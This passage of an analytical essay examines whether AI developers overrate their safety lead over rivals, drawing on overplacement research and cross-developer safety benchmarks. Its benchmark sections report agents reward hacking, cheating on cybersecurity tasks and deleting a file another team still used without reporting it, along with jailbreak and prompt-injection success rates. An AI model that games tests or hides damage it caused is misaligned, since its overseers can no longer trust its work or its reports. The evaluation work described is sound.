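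Overplacement does most damage in the second judgement. A rival may keep its safeguards secret or achieve the same protection with an unfamiliar method, so an outsider who can't find a safeguard may wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may also overrate their own measures and underrate those of competitors, and that competitive pressure could make this worse. They present this as a danger they have not measured.

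The third judgement can be wrong even if the company knows exactly what its rivals are doing. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, for example, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people. People who want help with a weapon might not know about the more permissive model, or might combine two models with different strengths.

A small error about rivals can grow when several companies use the same kind of rule. Suppose developer A blocks 95% of dangerous requests and developer B blocks 90%. Each underrates the other by 10 points and aims to stay 5 points above what it believes the other achieves. A thinks B blocks 80%, so it relaxes its own safeguards until they block 85%. A is now 5 points behind B but believes it is 5 points ahead. B then thinks A blocks 75% and relaxes to 80%, and A relaxes to 75% in response. Both companies in this example are trying to remain the safer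 one, whereas Williams and colleagues worry that a single irresponsible company could set off a race to the bottom.

OpenAI's clause offers some protection against such a spiral. Besides publishing evidence that it remains stricter, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. In the example, B could then point out A's mistake after the first step.

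Anthropic's newer rule, in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, instead requires Anthropic to do more when its rivals behave well. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it must do at least as well, and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay. If Anthropic underrated its rivals, it might never find the evidence that triggers either duty. The company acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgement.

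Overconfidence about capability would have the reverse effect under this policy. Anthropic also promises to delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model. If it wrongly thought it was far ahead, it would take more care than the rule was meant to require.

### Whether a careful company should build dangerous AI first

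These provisions rest on the argument, about as old as the leading AI companies, that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it had better be a careful company. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and it is one of the few internal documents in which a future AI executive compares developers. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society.

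Anthropic uses the argument to explain why it will no longer promise to pause alone. It writes in its policy that if one developer stopped while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

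Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now argue for limits that would bind everyone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they still wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they proposed requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed thresholds, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

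The argument depends on how much safer the company actually is than its rival. Suppose a rival left alone at the front would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company believes its own chance would be 4%, and that joining the race would add 3 percentage points because everyone would hurry. If it is sure to win, it expects to cut the risk from 10% to 7%. But if its own chance is really 8%, joining raises the risk to 11%. The company is still 2 points safer than its rival, but its entry adds 3 points, so a real advantage is not enough by itself to justify racing.

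Critics add that every developer can believe it is the safest. If five developers each believe this, all five have a reason to race, and at least four of them are wrong. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this kind of collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects partly on grounds of trust, and asks how far Anthropic broke its earlier promises. Anthropic was not alone in retreating. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, four companies have weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called "moving the goalposts".

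I think the critics are right that a company's decision to race is poor evidence of what it believes, since a company that only wanted the money would race too. Stepping aside for a safer rival would be better evidence. OpenAI promised something like this in its charter, saying it would stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. But a company that underrates its rivals' safety might never recognise such a project.

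### Asking developers to forecast test results

The most direct way to learn how a developer believes it compares with its rivals is to ask it to forecast test scores. Before an outside tester runs the same test on every developer's models, each developer could forecast its own score and its rivals' scores, and the tester could later check how accurate the forecasts were. The forecasts would show how large each developer believes the gap is, and the test results would give an estimate of the actual gap.

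The developer needs a reason to answer honestly. One way to provide it is a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer's model will beat a named rival's, the rule is:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the developer privately believes the model has a 60% chance of winning. The table shows what the developer should expect from each of three possible answers.

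| Stated probability | Penalty if it wins | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty for any belief, because stating a different probability adds the square of the difference to that penalty. Here, stating 90% instead of 60% adds 0.3², or 0.09. Moore and Healy used a quadratic rule to reward accurate forecasts in their trivia experiment.

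The same rule works for forecasts of scores. Suppose the developer from the earlier example forecasts 90 for itself and 70 for its rivals, and the results are 88 and 80. Its penalty would be 4 for its own score, which it missed by 2 points, and 100 for its rivals' score, which it missed by 10. Nearly all of the penalty would come from misjudging its rivals, so it would have a strong incentive to study them before the next test.

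One wrong forecast could come from bias or bad luck. If the developer forecasts ten tests and overestimates its lead on nine or more, luck is a poor explanation, because a forecaster equally likely to err in either direction would do that only about 1% of the time. That figure assumes the tests are independent, which ten tests of the same models would not be. Forecasts spread over several generations of models would be more convincing.

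It would also be hard to make the penalty large enough to matter to a company. If each full point of penalty cost $100,000, claiming 90% instead of 60% would cost $9,000 on average. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for a single quarter, and a confident public forecast could be worth far more than $9,000 as advertising. The tester could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by sealing the forecasts until the results are in and never publishing the individual answers.

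It would also help to collect forecasts from individual employees and pay them for accuracy. Executives, safety researchers and marketing staff may give quite different answers. If the safety researchers expected a lead of 5 points and the executives expected 20, the company's overplacement would be concentrated among the executives, who decide whether to relax its safeguards.

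## How much overplacement an unbiased developer would show

A developer knows much more about its own models than about its rivals', and this can lead even an honest and careful forecaster to overrate its lead. Suppose a developer forecasts the results of a common test and turns out to have overplaced itself by 11 points. Before concluding that the company is vain, an observer needs to estimate how much overplacement it would show without any vanity.

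### A model without vanity

Moore and Healy built a model that provides this baseline. They treat each score as the sum of two parts:

score = S + L

S is the average score on the test, and it is high if the test is easy. L is how far skill or luck puts a particular developer above or below that average. Before the test, a developer expects S to be about m, the prior mean of S, and expects L to be zero for itself and for everyone else. It therefore starts out believing it is no better than its rivals.

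The developer is unsure about both parts. Let vS be the variance (the average squared error) of its guess about S, and vL the variance it expects between developers. It then learns that its own score is x. If x is higher than m, the test may have been easy or the developer may have done unusually well, and the score by itself can't show which. The best estimate divides the surprise between the two explanations in proportion to their variances. The share that goes to the developer's own skill or luck is

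b = vL / (vS + vL)

and the rest goes to the ease of the test. An easy test would have helped the rivals too, but the developer's own skill would not, so it raises its estimate of their score only by the part it puts down to ease:

expected score of rivals = m + (1 − b) × (x − m) = b × m + (1 − b) × x

The developer believes its lead is x minus this estimate, or b × (x − m). So it will think it is ahead if it did better than it expected, and behind if it did worse.

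For example, suppose a developer expected a score of about 60 and considers the two variances equal, so b is 0.5. Its model scores 88. The developer attributes half of the 28-point surprise to an easy test and half to its own skill, so it expects its rivals to score 74. They actually average 85. The developer believes it leads by 14 points when it leads by 3, so it overplaces itself by 11 points without any bias in its own favor.

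On a hard test, the same reasoning leads the developer to underplace itself instead. If its model scores 20, the developer expects its rivals to score 40, but they average 18. It believes it is 20 points behind when it is 2 points ahead, an error of 22 points.

The developer can reason soundly and still make both errors. It did not know how easy the test would be for everyone, so it treated part of its unexpected result as evidence about itself. Over many tests, some easier than expected and some harder, its errors would average out to zero.

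Developers often don't know their own scores exactly either. Suppose a developer's model scores 88 on internal tests, but the developer knows that these tests are imprecise, with an error variance half as large as vS or vL. It should then move its estimate of itself towards 60 as well, to 82.4, and its estimate of its rivals further, to 71.2. If the true scores are 88 and 85, the developer underrates itself by 5.6 points and its rivals by 13.8, so it still overplaces itself by 8.2 points.

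Moore and Healy don't claim that people calculate like this. The errors will run in the predicted direction as long as people's estimates fall between what they expected beforehand and what they then observed, and people know less about others than about themselves. The size of the errors is much less certain.

### What happened in the trivia experiment

The students in Moore and Healy's trivia experiment behaved roughly as the model predicts, overplacing themselves on easy quizzes and underplacing themselves on hard ones. On the medium quizzes, where scores were close to what they had expected, their average error was only 0.04. Students tended to underrate their standing most on the quizzes where they most overrated their scores; the correlation between overestimation and overplacement across the quizzes was −0.64.

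*Bayesian Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy's shorter paper on the same experiment, reports how participants' beliefs changed. The table shows average estimates out of 10.

| Quiz | Before the quiz: self / other | After the quiz: self / other | Actual own score | Estimate of other after learning own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 / 5.15 | 8.64 / 8.26 | 8.86 | 8.50 |
| Medium | 5.30 / 5.34 | 5.93 / 6.15 | 5.92 | 6.21 |
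| Hard | 5.63 / 5.58 | 1.50 / 2.95 | 0.71 | 2.35 |

Before each quiz, participants expected the other person to do about as well as they would, even though Moore and Healy had advertised for people to take trivia quizzes for money, which probably attracted people who thought they were good at trivia. Participants raised their estimates of both scores after an easy quiz and lowered them after a hard one, but both times they changed their estimate of the other person's score less.

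The averages also give a rough value for b. Once participants knew their own scores, they gave their earlier expectation a weight of about 0.10 on easy quizzes and about 0.34 on hard ones when estimating the other person's score, so no single value of b fits both. Moore and Healy suggest that participants had better information on easy quizzes. Someone who can name the capital of the United States knows they are right and that most others will be too, but few people know whether anyone else can name the country's best-selling album. If the same is true of safety tests, developers will misjudge their standing more on hard tests than on easy ones.

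Participants who were less sure about the other person's score made larger errors in both directions, which supports the idea that missing information caused the errors. The model does not explain participants' overprecision. Their 90% ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time before the quiz, when they knew least, and about 86% of the time just after it.

Experience didn't reduce overplacement much. Participants learned both scores after every quiz, but they overplaced themselves on easy quizzes by 0.56 points in the first block of three quizzes and still by 0.36 in the last, with no steady decline in between. They couldn't infer from feedback on one quiz how easy the next would be. Developers may face a similar problem if each generation of models is given new tests.

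### What this predicts for developers

The model predicts that developers will overplace themselves on safety tasks that turn out easier than they expected, and underplace themselves on those that turn out harder. Refusing plainly harmful requests is probably easy for most leading developers by now, while withstanding every jailbreak is hard. The theory was tested on trivia quizzes, and its predictions could be wrong for companies.

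A developer may also go from underrating itself against its rivals to overrating itself as a task becomes routine. Moore and Healy point out that new drivers tend to think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers tend to think they are better. Similarly, a developer struggling with a new kind of attack may assume that its rivals have a better defence. Once it has a working defence, it may underestimate how many rivals have one too.

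Rare harms should produce the same combination of pessimism and overplacement. Smokers overestimate their own chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people overestimate a rare risk for themselves and overestimate it even more for others. A developer could therefore sincerely overestimate both the danger from its own models and how much safer they are than its rivals' models.

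Practices that rivals hide should produce more overplacement than practices everyone can see, if most companies do well at them. In surveys, people are more likely to think they exceed others in honesty than in friendliness, which Moore and Healy attribute to honesty being harder to observe in others. A developer can't easily see how a rival monitors its models during training or protects the models' weights. If the developer's own monitoring works better than it expected, it will probably underestimate how well its rivals' monitoring works.

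Developers should overplace themselves less on public models than on hidden practices, because they can test their rivals' public models. Meta tested prompt injection on both Claude and Muse Spark, so it did not have to guess Claude's rate from Muse Spark's. If a developer overplaced itself as much on public models it had tested as on hidden practices, missing information would be a poor explanation for the overplacement.

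Companies differ from Moore and Healy's students in ways that could push the error in either direction. A company can hire its rivals' former staff and read their system cards, which should reduce its ignorance. It may also know about all its own near misses but only its rivals' public incidents, which could make it underplace itself. But the students started out neutral and were paid for accuracy. A company founded because existing ones seemed careless probably doesn't start out neutral, and its staff earn more if customers believe it is safer.

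The model also shows how much of a particular error needs another explanation. The developer in the earlier example rated itself at 90 and its rivals at 70, but a common test gave 88 and 80, so it overplaced itself by 12 points. Suppose it had expected scores of about 60 before it started testing.

| Weight on earlier expectation (b) | What an unbiased developer would expect rivals to score | Overplacement it would show | Left to explain |
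|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 84 | −2 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 70 | 12 | 0 |

If b is 0.67, an unbiased developer would also have overrated its lead by 12 points. If b is 0.2, it would have underrated its lead by 2 points, and the 14-point difference between its estimate and the real developer's would need some other explanation.

An observer could estimate b from past tests. The spread of developers' scores on the same test gives vL, and the typical gap between the average score and developers' forecasts of it gives vS. If developers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and their forecasts of the average typically miss by 10, then b is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2. Without such a history, the observer can only say that missing information might account for the error.

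### How many developers can reasonably think they are the safest

Most comparative claims come without a forecast, so an observer may know only that several developers say they are better than most. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this pattern alone does not prove overconfidence, because people who update their beliefs perfectly rationally can produce it. Researchers had previously treated such patterns as proof of overconfidence.

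Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, an earlier version of the article, use drivers as an example. A third of drivers are highly skilled and never have an accident. Another third have a 40% chance of one in a given period, and the last third have an 80% chance. Nobody knows at first which group they belong to. After one period, 60% of all drivers have not had an accident, and each of them can work out the chance that they are highly skilled:

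1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 5/9

So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that they are more likely than not to be in the top third. The 40% who had an accident know that they are not in it. Averaged over all drivers, the chance of being in the top third is 60% × 5/9, or one third, as it should be. Similarly, a developer that has never had a serious public incident has some reason to think it is safer than average, and so does every other developer with the same record.

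When people are unsure of their own skill, any share of them short of 100% can rationally believe they are probably above the median. If everyone knew their own skill exactly, no more than half could correctly rate themselves above it.

More specific beliefs have stricter limits. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, prove that if a share x of people give themselves a probability of at least q of being in the top y, their beliefs can all be rational only if

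q × x ≤ y

For example, at most 40% of people can rationally think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 20%. In a 1981 survey by Svenson, 46% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 20% for skill. If they meant they had at least an even chance of being there, that is 6 percentage points too many. Comparing 46% with 20% would suggest an excess of 26 points.

For the claim to be "safest", the limit follows from counting. At most one developer can be the safest on a given measure at a given time. Suppose that all developers start with the same correct prior beliefs and update them rationally. A developer that gives itself a 50% chance of being the safest will then be right half the time, and in general a developer that gives itself probability q or more will be right at least that often. Let K be the number of developers that do so. The expected number of them that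 are right is at least q × E[K], where E[K] is the expected value of K, and it can't exceed one. Therefore:

E[K] ≤ 1/q

If developers are unbiased, then on average at most two of them can give themselves at least a 50% chance of being the safest, however many developers there are. The limit is 1.25 for a chance of at least 80%, and about 1.11 for at least 90%.

However, the limit applies to an average over many cases, and a single industry can exceed it. For example, eight industries might have nine developers each, with one audit per industry. In seven industries, only the safest developer passes. In the eighth, all nine pass. There are 16 passes, and 8 of them go to the safest developer in an industry. A developer that passes and doesn't know which kind of industry it is in should therefore give itself a 50% chance of being the safest. On average, two developers per industry do so, which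 equals the limit. But an observer who looked only at the eighth industry would find nine unbiased developers that each gave themselves a 50% chance.

If nine developers are rational, they can all give themselves a 50% chance of being the safest at most one time in eight. For 90%, the limit is one time in 72. Benoît and Dubra give a similar example with two firms that take a test. The more skilled firm always passes, and the less skilled one passes half the time. Both therefore pass half the time, and each then rationally believes it has a two-thirds chance of being the more skilled.

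An observer should count the claims over several generations of models before concluding that there are too many. The claims must also concern the same measure at the same time, which rules out comparing Anthropic's 2025 claim about Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 2026 claim about Astra. Developers rarely state a probability, so Anthropic's "we suspect" could mean 90%, or it could mean 60%, which an average of 1.67 developers could rationally believe of themselves. Even a clear excess over many generations would not prove vanity, because the developers might have started with different prior beliefs.

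### Whether people flatter themselves anyway

Missing information could explain a lot of overplacement, but people may also flatter themselves. Several experiments have tested for self-flattery by checking whether people's beliefs go beyond what rational updating allows.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore ran two experiments. In the first, 129 people saw a sample of logic and maths puzzles before taking a 20-question test. They could bet $10 on their own rank or on drawing a blue poker chip from a bag with known odds.

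| Choice | Share who bet on themselves | Most that could rationally do so |
|---|---|---|
| Top half, or a 50% draw | 74% | Any share |
| Top 30%, or a 50% draw | 51.9% | 60% |
| Top half, or a 60% draw | 64.3% | 83.3% |

None of these shares exceeds its limit. Researchers had previously read results like the 74% figure as overconfidence, but that figure is compatible with rational beliefs.

At least half of those who bet on reaching the top 30% should have got there, but only 32.8% did. A rational group would have had less than a 1% chance of doing that badly. Among those who chose to bet on reaching the top half rather than take a draw with a 60% chance of winning, 54.9% succeeded. At least 60% should have, but the shortfall is small enough to be luck.

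In the second experiment, 74 people stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule designed to reward honest answers. The average should have been 50%, or almost 52% allowing for rounding, but it was 67.2%. Those who had answered all five practice questions correctly predicted a 71% chance on average and succeeded 71% of the time. Those who had answered three or four correctly were just as confident but succeeded only about 40% of the time. If developers behave similarly, we should expect the most overplacement from those that are fairly good at safety, and an observer could be too suspicious of the safest developer.

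Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked people how likely they thought they were to hold each possible position in the population, instead of asking them to name just one. A single answer such as "top 30%" doesn't show whether someone is sure of it or only thinks it more likely than not. They found that people's beliefs were inconsistent with rational updating, and concluded that a psychological bias was partly responsible for overplacement.

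Burks and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They paid people to predict which fifth of the quiz-takers they would fall into, then compared their predictions with their results. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020), people who cared more about their social image placed themselves higher. Burks and colleagues suggested that people overstate their ability in order to impress others. If so, some of what looks like overplacement is closer to self-promotion than to sincere belief.

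A more recent experiment, *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025), seems to support self-flattery but is harder to interpret. It repeated part of a 2005 study in which Hoelzl and Rustichini let groups vote on whether to award bonuses to the top half of scorers on a vocabulary test or to pick the winners by rolling dice. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% voted for the test. Protte repeated this condition online with 182 German speakers and two versions of the lottery, and 74.4% and 71.7% voted for the test.

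Protte used word analogies instead of vocabulary, and participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right, compared with about 7 on the original hard test. Moore and Healy's model predicts more votes for an easier test, so Protte's result does not show that people have become vainer since 2005 or that the original result was a fluke. Only 10% of those who got none of the three sample questions right voted for the test, compared with 83% of those who got all three right, as we would expect if people were learning about their own ability. Any share of voters could also rationally prefer a test that rewards the top half, so the vote could not have shown true overplacement in either year.

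In Protte's experiment, 40.8% of those who expected to score no better than the group average still voted for the test, so some voters had reasons unrelated to confidence. Some people prefer to have the outcome depend on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli measured how much this preference distorts the usual experiments by letting people choose between bets on their performance in two tasks, so that they were betting on themselves either way. The average stated chance of being in the top half fell to 54%, still significantly above the rational 50%. The researchers estimate that at least 68% of what the usual method would count as overconfidence was deliberate overreporting.

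I put more weight on the 54% than on the 67.2% from the earlier experiment. In that experiment, overstating one's chances by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average, so people lost little by giving a flattering answer. A developer that exaggerates in public may lose nothing and may gain customers.

Another innocent explanation for some of the poor results is that people may judge their general ability correctly but misunderstand what a particular quiz measures. Benoît, Dubra and Moore acknowledge that if subjects expected a test of inductive reasoning and got one of deductive reasoning, too few would reach the rank they had bet on, even if they weren't overconfident. Similarly, a developer could be right that it leads on the kind of safety it works on and still do worse than it expected on a benchmark that measures something else.

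Still, the experiments probably do show some real self-flattery. Researchers have found it with several different designs, and a small excess remained when Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli removed the preference for betting on oneself. But two proper tests, one of them Moore and Healy's, found no general bias. Self-flattery also didn't grow when Benoît, Dubra and Moore gave some participants more reason for it by telling them that the puzzles measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. These participants scored lower than the others but were no more likely to bet on themselves.

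Companies may have a stronger motive to overrate themselves than the participants did. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli cite Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), who found that people who can earn money by persuading others of their ability may deceive themselves as well. A developer that spends years telling customers it is the safest has much more money at stake, though it also has employees whose job is to find its faults.

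Forecasts on several tests could help separate self-flattery from missing information. A developer that only lacks information should overplace itself on tests that turn out easier than it expected and underplace itself on harder ones, while a vain developer should rate itself too highly on both. The most useful tests are those where the developer scores about what it expected, because the model predicts no overplacement there on average. Moore and Healy found close to none on their medium quizzes. If a developer repeatedly expected 60, scored 60 and forecast a lead 10 points larger than the real one, uncertainty about how easy the tests were would not explain the error.

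## Measuring the gap between models with common tests

An observer who knows how far ahead a developer thinks it is also needs to estimate its actual lead. For models, the best evidence is a common test, and these used to be scarce. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tabulated the results that developers and benchmark authors had reported for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Only 17 of the 120 pairings of model and benchmark had a full, up-to-date result. GPT-4o had none, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had only two of the five tests in common.

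Two much larger comparisons appeared on December 1, 2026. They are the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results kept by the AI security company Gray Swan.

### What a fair comparison needs

The models being compared have to face the same questions, number of attempts and scoring. They should also come from the same period, because a single generation can change a developer's position. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did this in 14.1% of cases and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, but Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November, scored 8.0%. OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.8%, which puts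 it 62 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash but 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Neon.

The tester should use the product in the same form as its users will. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several set-ups of the same model before its release. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one biology test. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them. A buyer who will use the model through OpenAI's own service needs the second result, but the first is also useful because it shows how much of the protection came from the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

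Private test questions are more reliable than public ones, because a model can look up public answers or learn them in training. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of models attempting 40 public cybersecurity tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet three times and its o3 once. It found no such case among the Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. These tasks tested ability, but models could also find answers to public safety questions, and as in this case it might help one developer more than others.

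Finally, the tester should publish every result. If two developers are equally safe and take ten tests, each will probably win about five, and someone who publishes only three of the ten could show either of them winning 3–0. Gray Swan promises to publish everything it measures, but it doesn't run every model on every benchmark. It lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, and it has tested 54 models for misuse safeguards but only 20 for reward hacking. An observer should compare two models only on tests both have taken, since an average over different tests could favour the model given easier ones.

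### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Four of the five evaluations in the Safety Index are versions of public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model keeps refusing when users try common ways to get around its safeguards.

The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including help with hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also left out data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. It plans to add all four later. For now, a developer that ranks first can say that its model handles plainly harmful requests best, but it can't use the index to show that its model is less manipulative.

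The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as a request for help with an attack and a question about defending against one, so as not to reward a model for refusing everything. A model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first. The choice of weight can determine which model scores highest. The table shows two invented models, and a third that refuses everything, under two possible weights.

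| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if refusals count double | Score if refusals count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| B | 88% | 92% | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 80.0 |

Neither weight is wrong, because a regulator worried about weapons might prefer A, and a hospital that needs answers about drug overdoses might prefer B. If two developers have similar combined scores, comparing the two rates separately is more informative.

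Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without added filters. It says it wants to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. This is reasonable for judging misuse, because such a person would not install a filter.

Testing a proprietary model with its service's filter on makes it harder to tell whose model is safer by itself. Suppose an open model and a proprietary model both refuse 85% of harmful requests, and the proprietary model's service has a filter that catches two thirds of the rest. The proprietary model will score 95% and the open one 85%, although the models themselves refuse equally often. A company that planned to run the open model behind a similar filter would be wrong to expect a 10-point difference.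 It would do better to ask for a comparison with the same filter on both models.

Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results in its original article and updates a separate leaderboard as new models arrive. An observer can therefore check a claim from December 2026 against scores from the same month, even after the leaderboard has changed.

### What Gray Swan measures

Gray Swan's tracker covers more kinds of safety. Its researchers write its 17 benchmarks and run new models on them. Two of the benchmarks estimate how likely a single attempt is to break through a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. GPT-6.2 Sol, the other OpenAI model released that day, failed 2.3% and 3.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon did worse than both, at 5.7% and 6.2%.

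The reward-hacking benchmark tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The seven best models all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, the four open-weight models between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%.

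Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering a user, for example to keep them talking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. An observer would need a rival's scores on the same two benchmarks to tell whether Google is ahead. The higher score for dark patterns doesn't show that they are Google's bigger problem, because one benchmark may be harder than the other.

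The size of a lead can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. For prompt injection, Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon came first at 2.3%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If each attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then:

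chance of at least one success in 15 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

By this formula, a single attack works about 17% of the time against Nemotron and about 0.16% of the time against Argon. Nemotron therefore looks about 110 times as vulnerable as Argon to a single attack, but about 40 times as vulnerable over 15 attacks. These figures are rough because real attacks differ in strength, but they show why an observer should record the number of attempts along with the score.

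Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are talking to, so they can't go easier on a company they like. 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the competition that ended on November 27. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the weakest, with 11.4%.

### Who pays the testers

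Outsiders have to trust Gray Swan to write fair questions because it keeps them secret. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers.

It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's model came last in both the prompt injection test and the November competition. This is some evidence that the partnership has not skewed the results in Nvidia's favour, but it is not evidence about the companies that did well.

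Artificial Analysis describes its benchmarks as independent on its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Calling them independent doesn't establish who pays for them or who can change them. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release models, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the Safety Index, and industry partners identified the harms that the index covers first. Partners can influence a ranking by choosing harms, without anyone altering a score, and a test may favour its maker even if everyone involved is honest.

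Gray Swan is also one of the index's supporting partners, so the two testers may share some assumptions about what safety means. If both find that a developer is ahead, that is still better evidence than either result alone.

### Where the rankings agree

The table compares models from several developers on the tests that allow a direct comparison. The figures are failure rates in percent, so lower is safer. The first four rows come from Gray Swan. The last comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave each model 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it broke the rules to take a shortcut, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

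| Test | Results, safest first |
|---|---|
| Helping with chemical weapons, one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 |
| Helping with biological weapons, one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0, Grok 4.7 50.9 |
| Prompt injection, 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5, Claude models close behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 |
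| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1, GPT-5.5 11.4, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6, GPT-5.4 14.1 |

OpenAI's newest model beats Google's Neon on all three tests they share here. Google leads on prompt injection, with Anthropic close behind. A company whose agents read email from strangers should probably care most about prompt injection, while one that leaves agents to finish work unsupervised might care more about reward hacking, so a single overall ranking wouldn't help either company much.

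Anthropic and OpenAI rank in opposite order on the two tests of cheating. This may be because the tests measure different behaviour, since AISI used only cybersecurity tasks, or because the models changed. AISI tested GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, while the leading OpenAI models on Gray Swan's benchmark are from the GPT-6 generation. Testing the older models on Gray Swan's benchmark, or the newer ones on AISI's, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does, it would be wrong to say that either company's models generally cheat less.

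The tests' results are more consistent for large differences than for small ones. In Gray Swan's test, closed models resisted prompt injection much better than open ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI found that safeguard strength varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. But developers' claims against each other usually concern the few companies near the top, where the gaps are much smaller.

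### Telling a lead from chance

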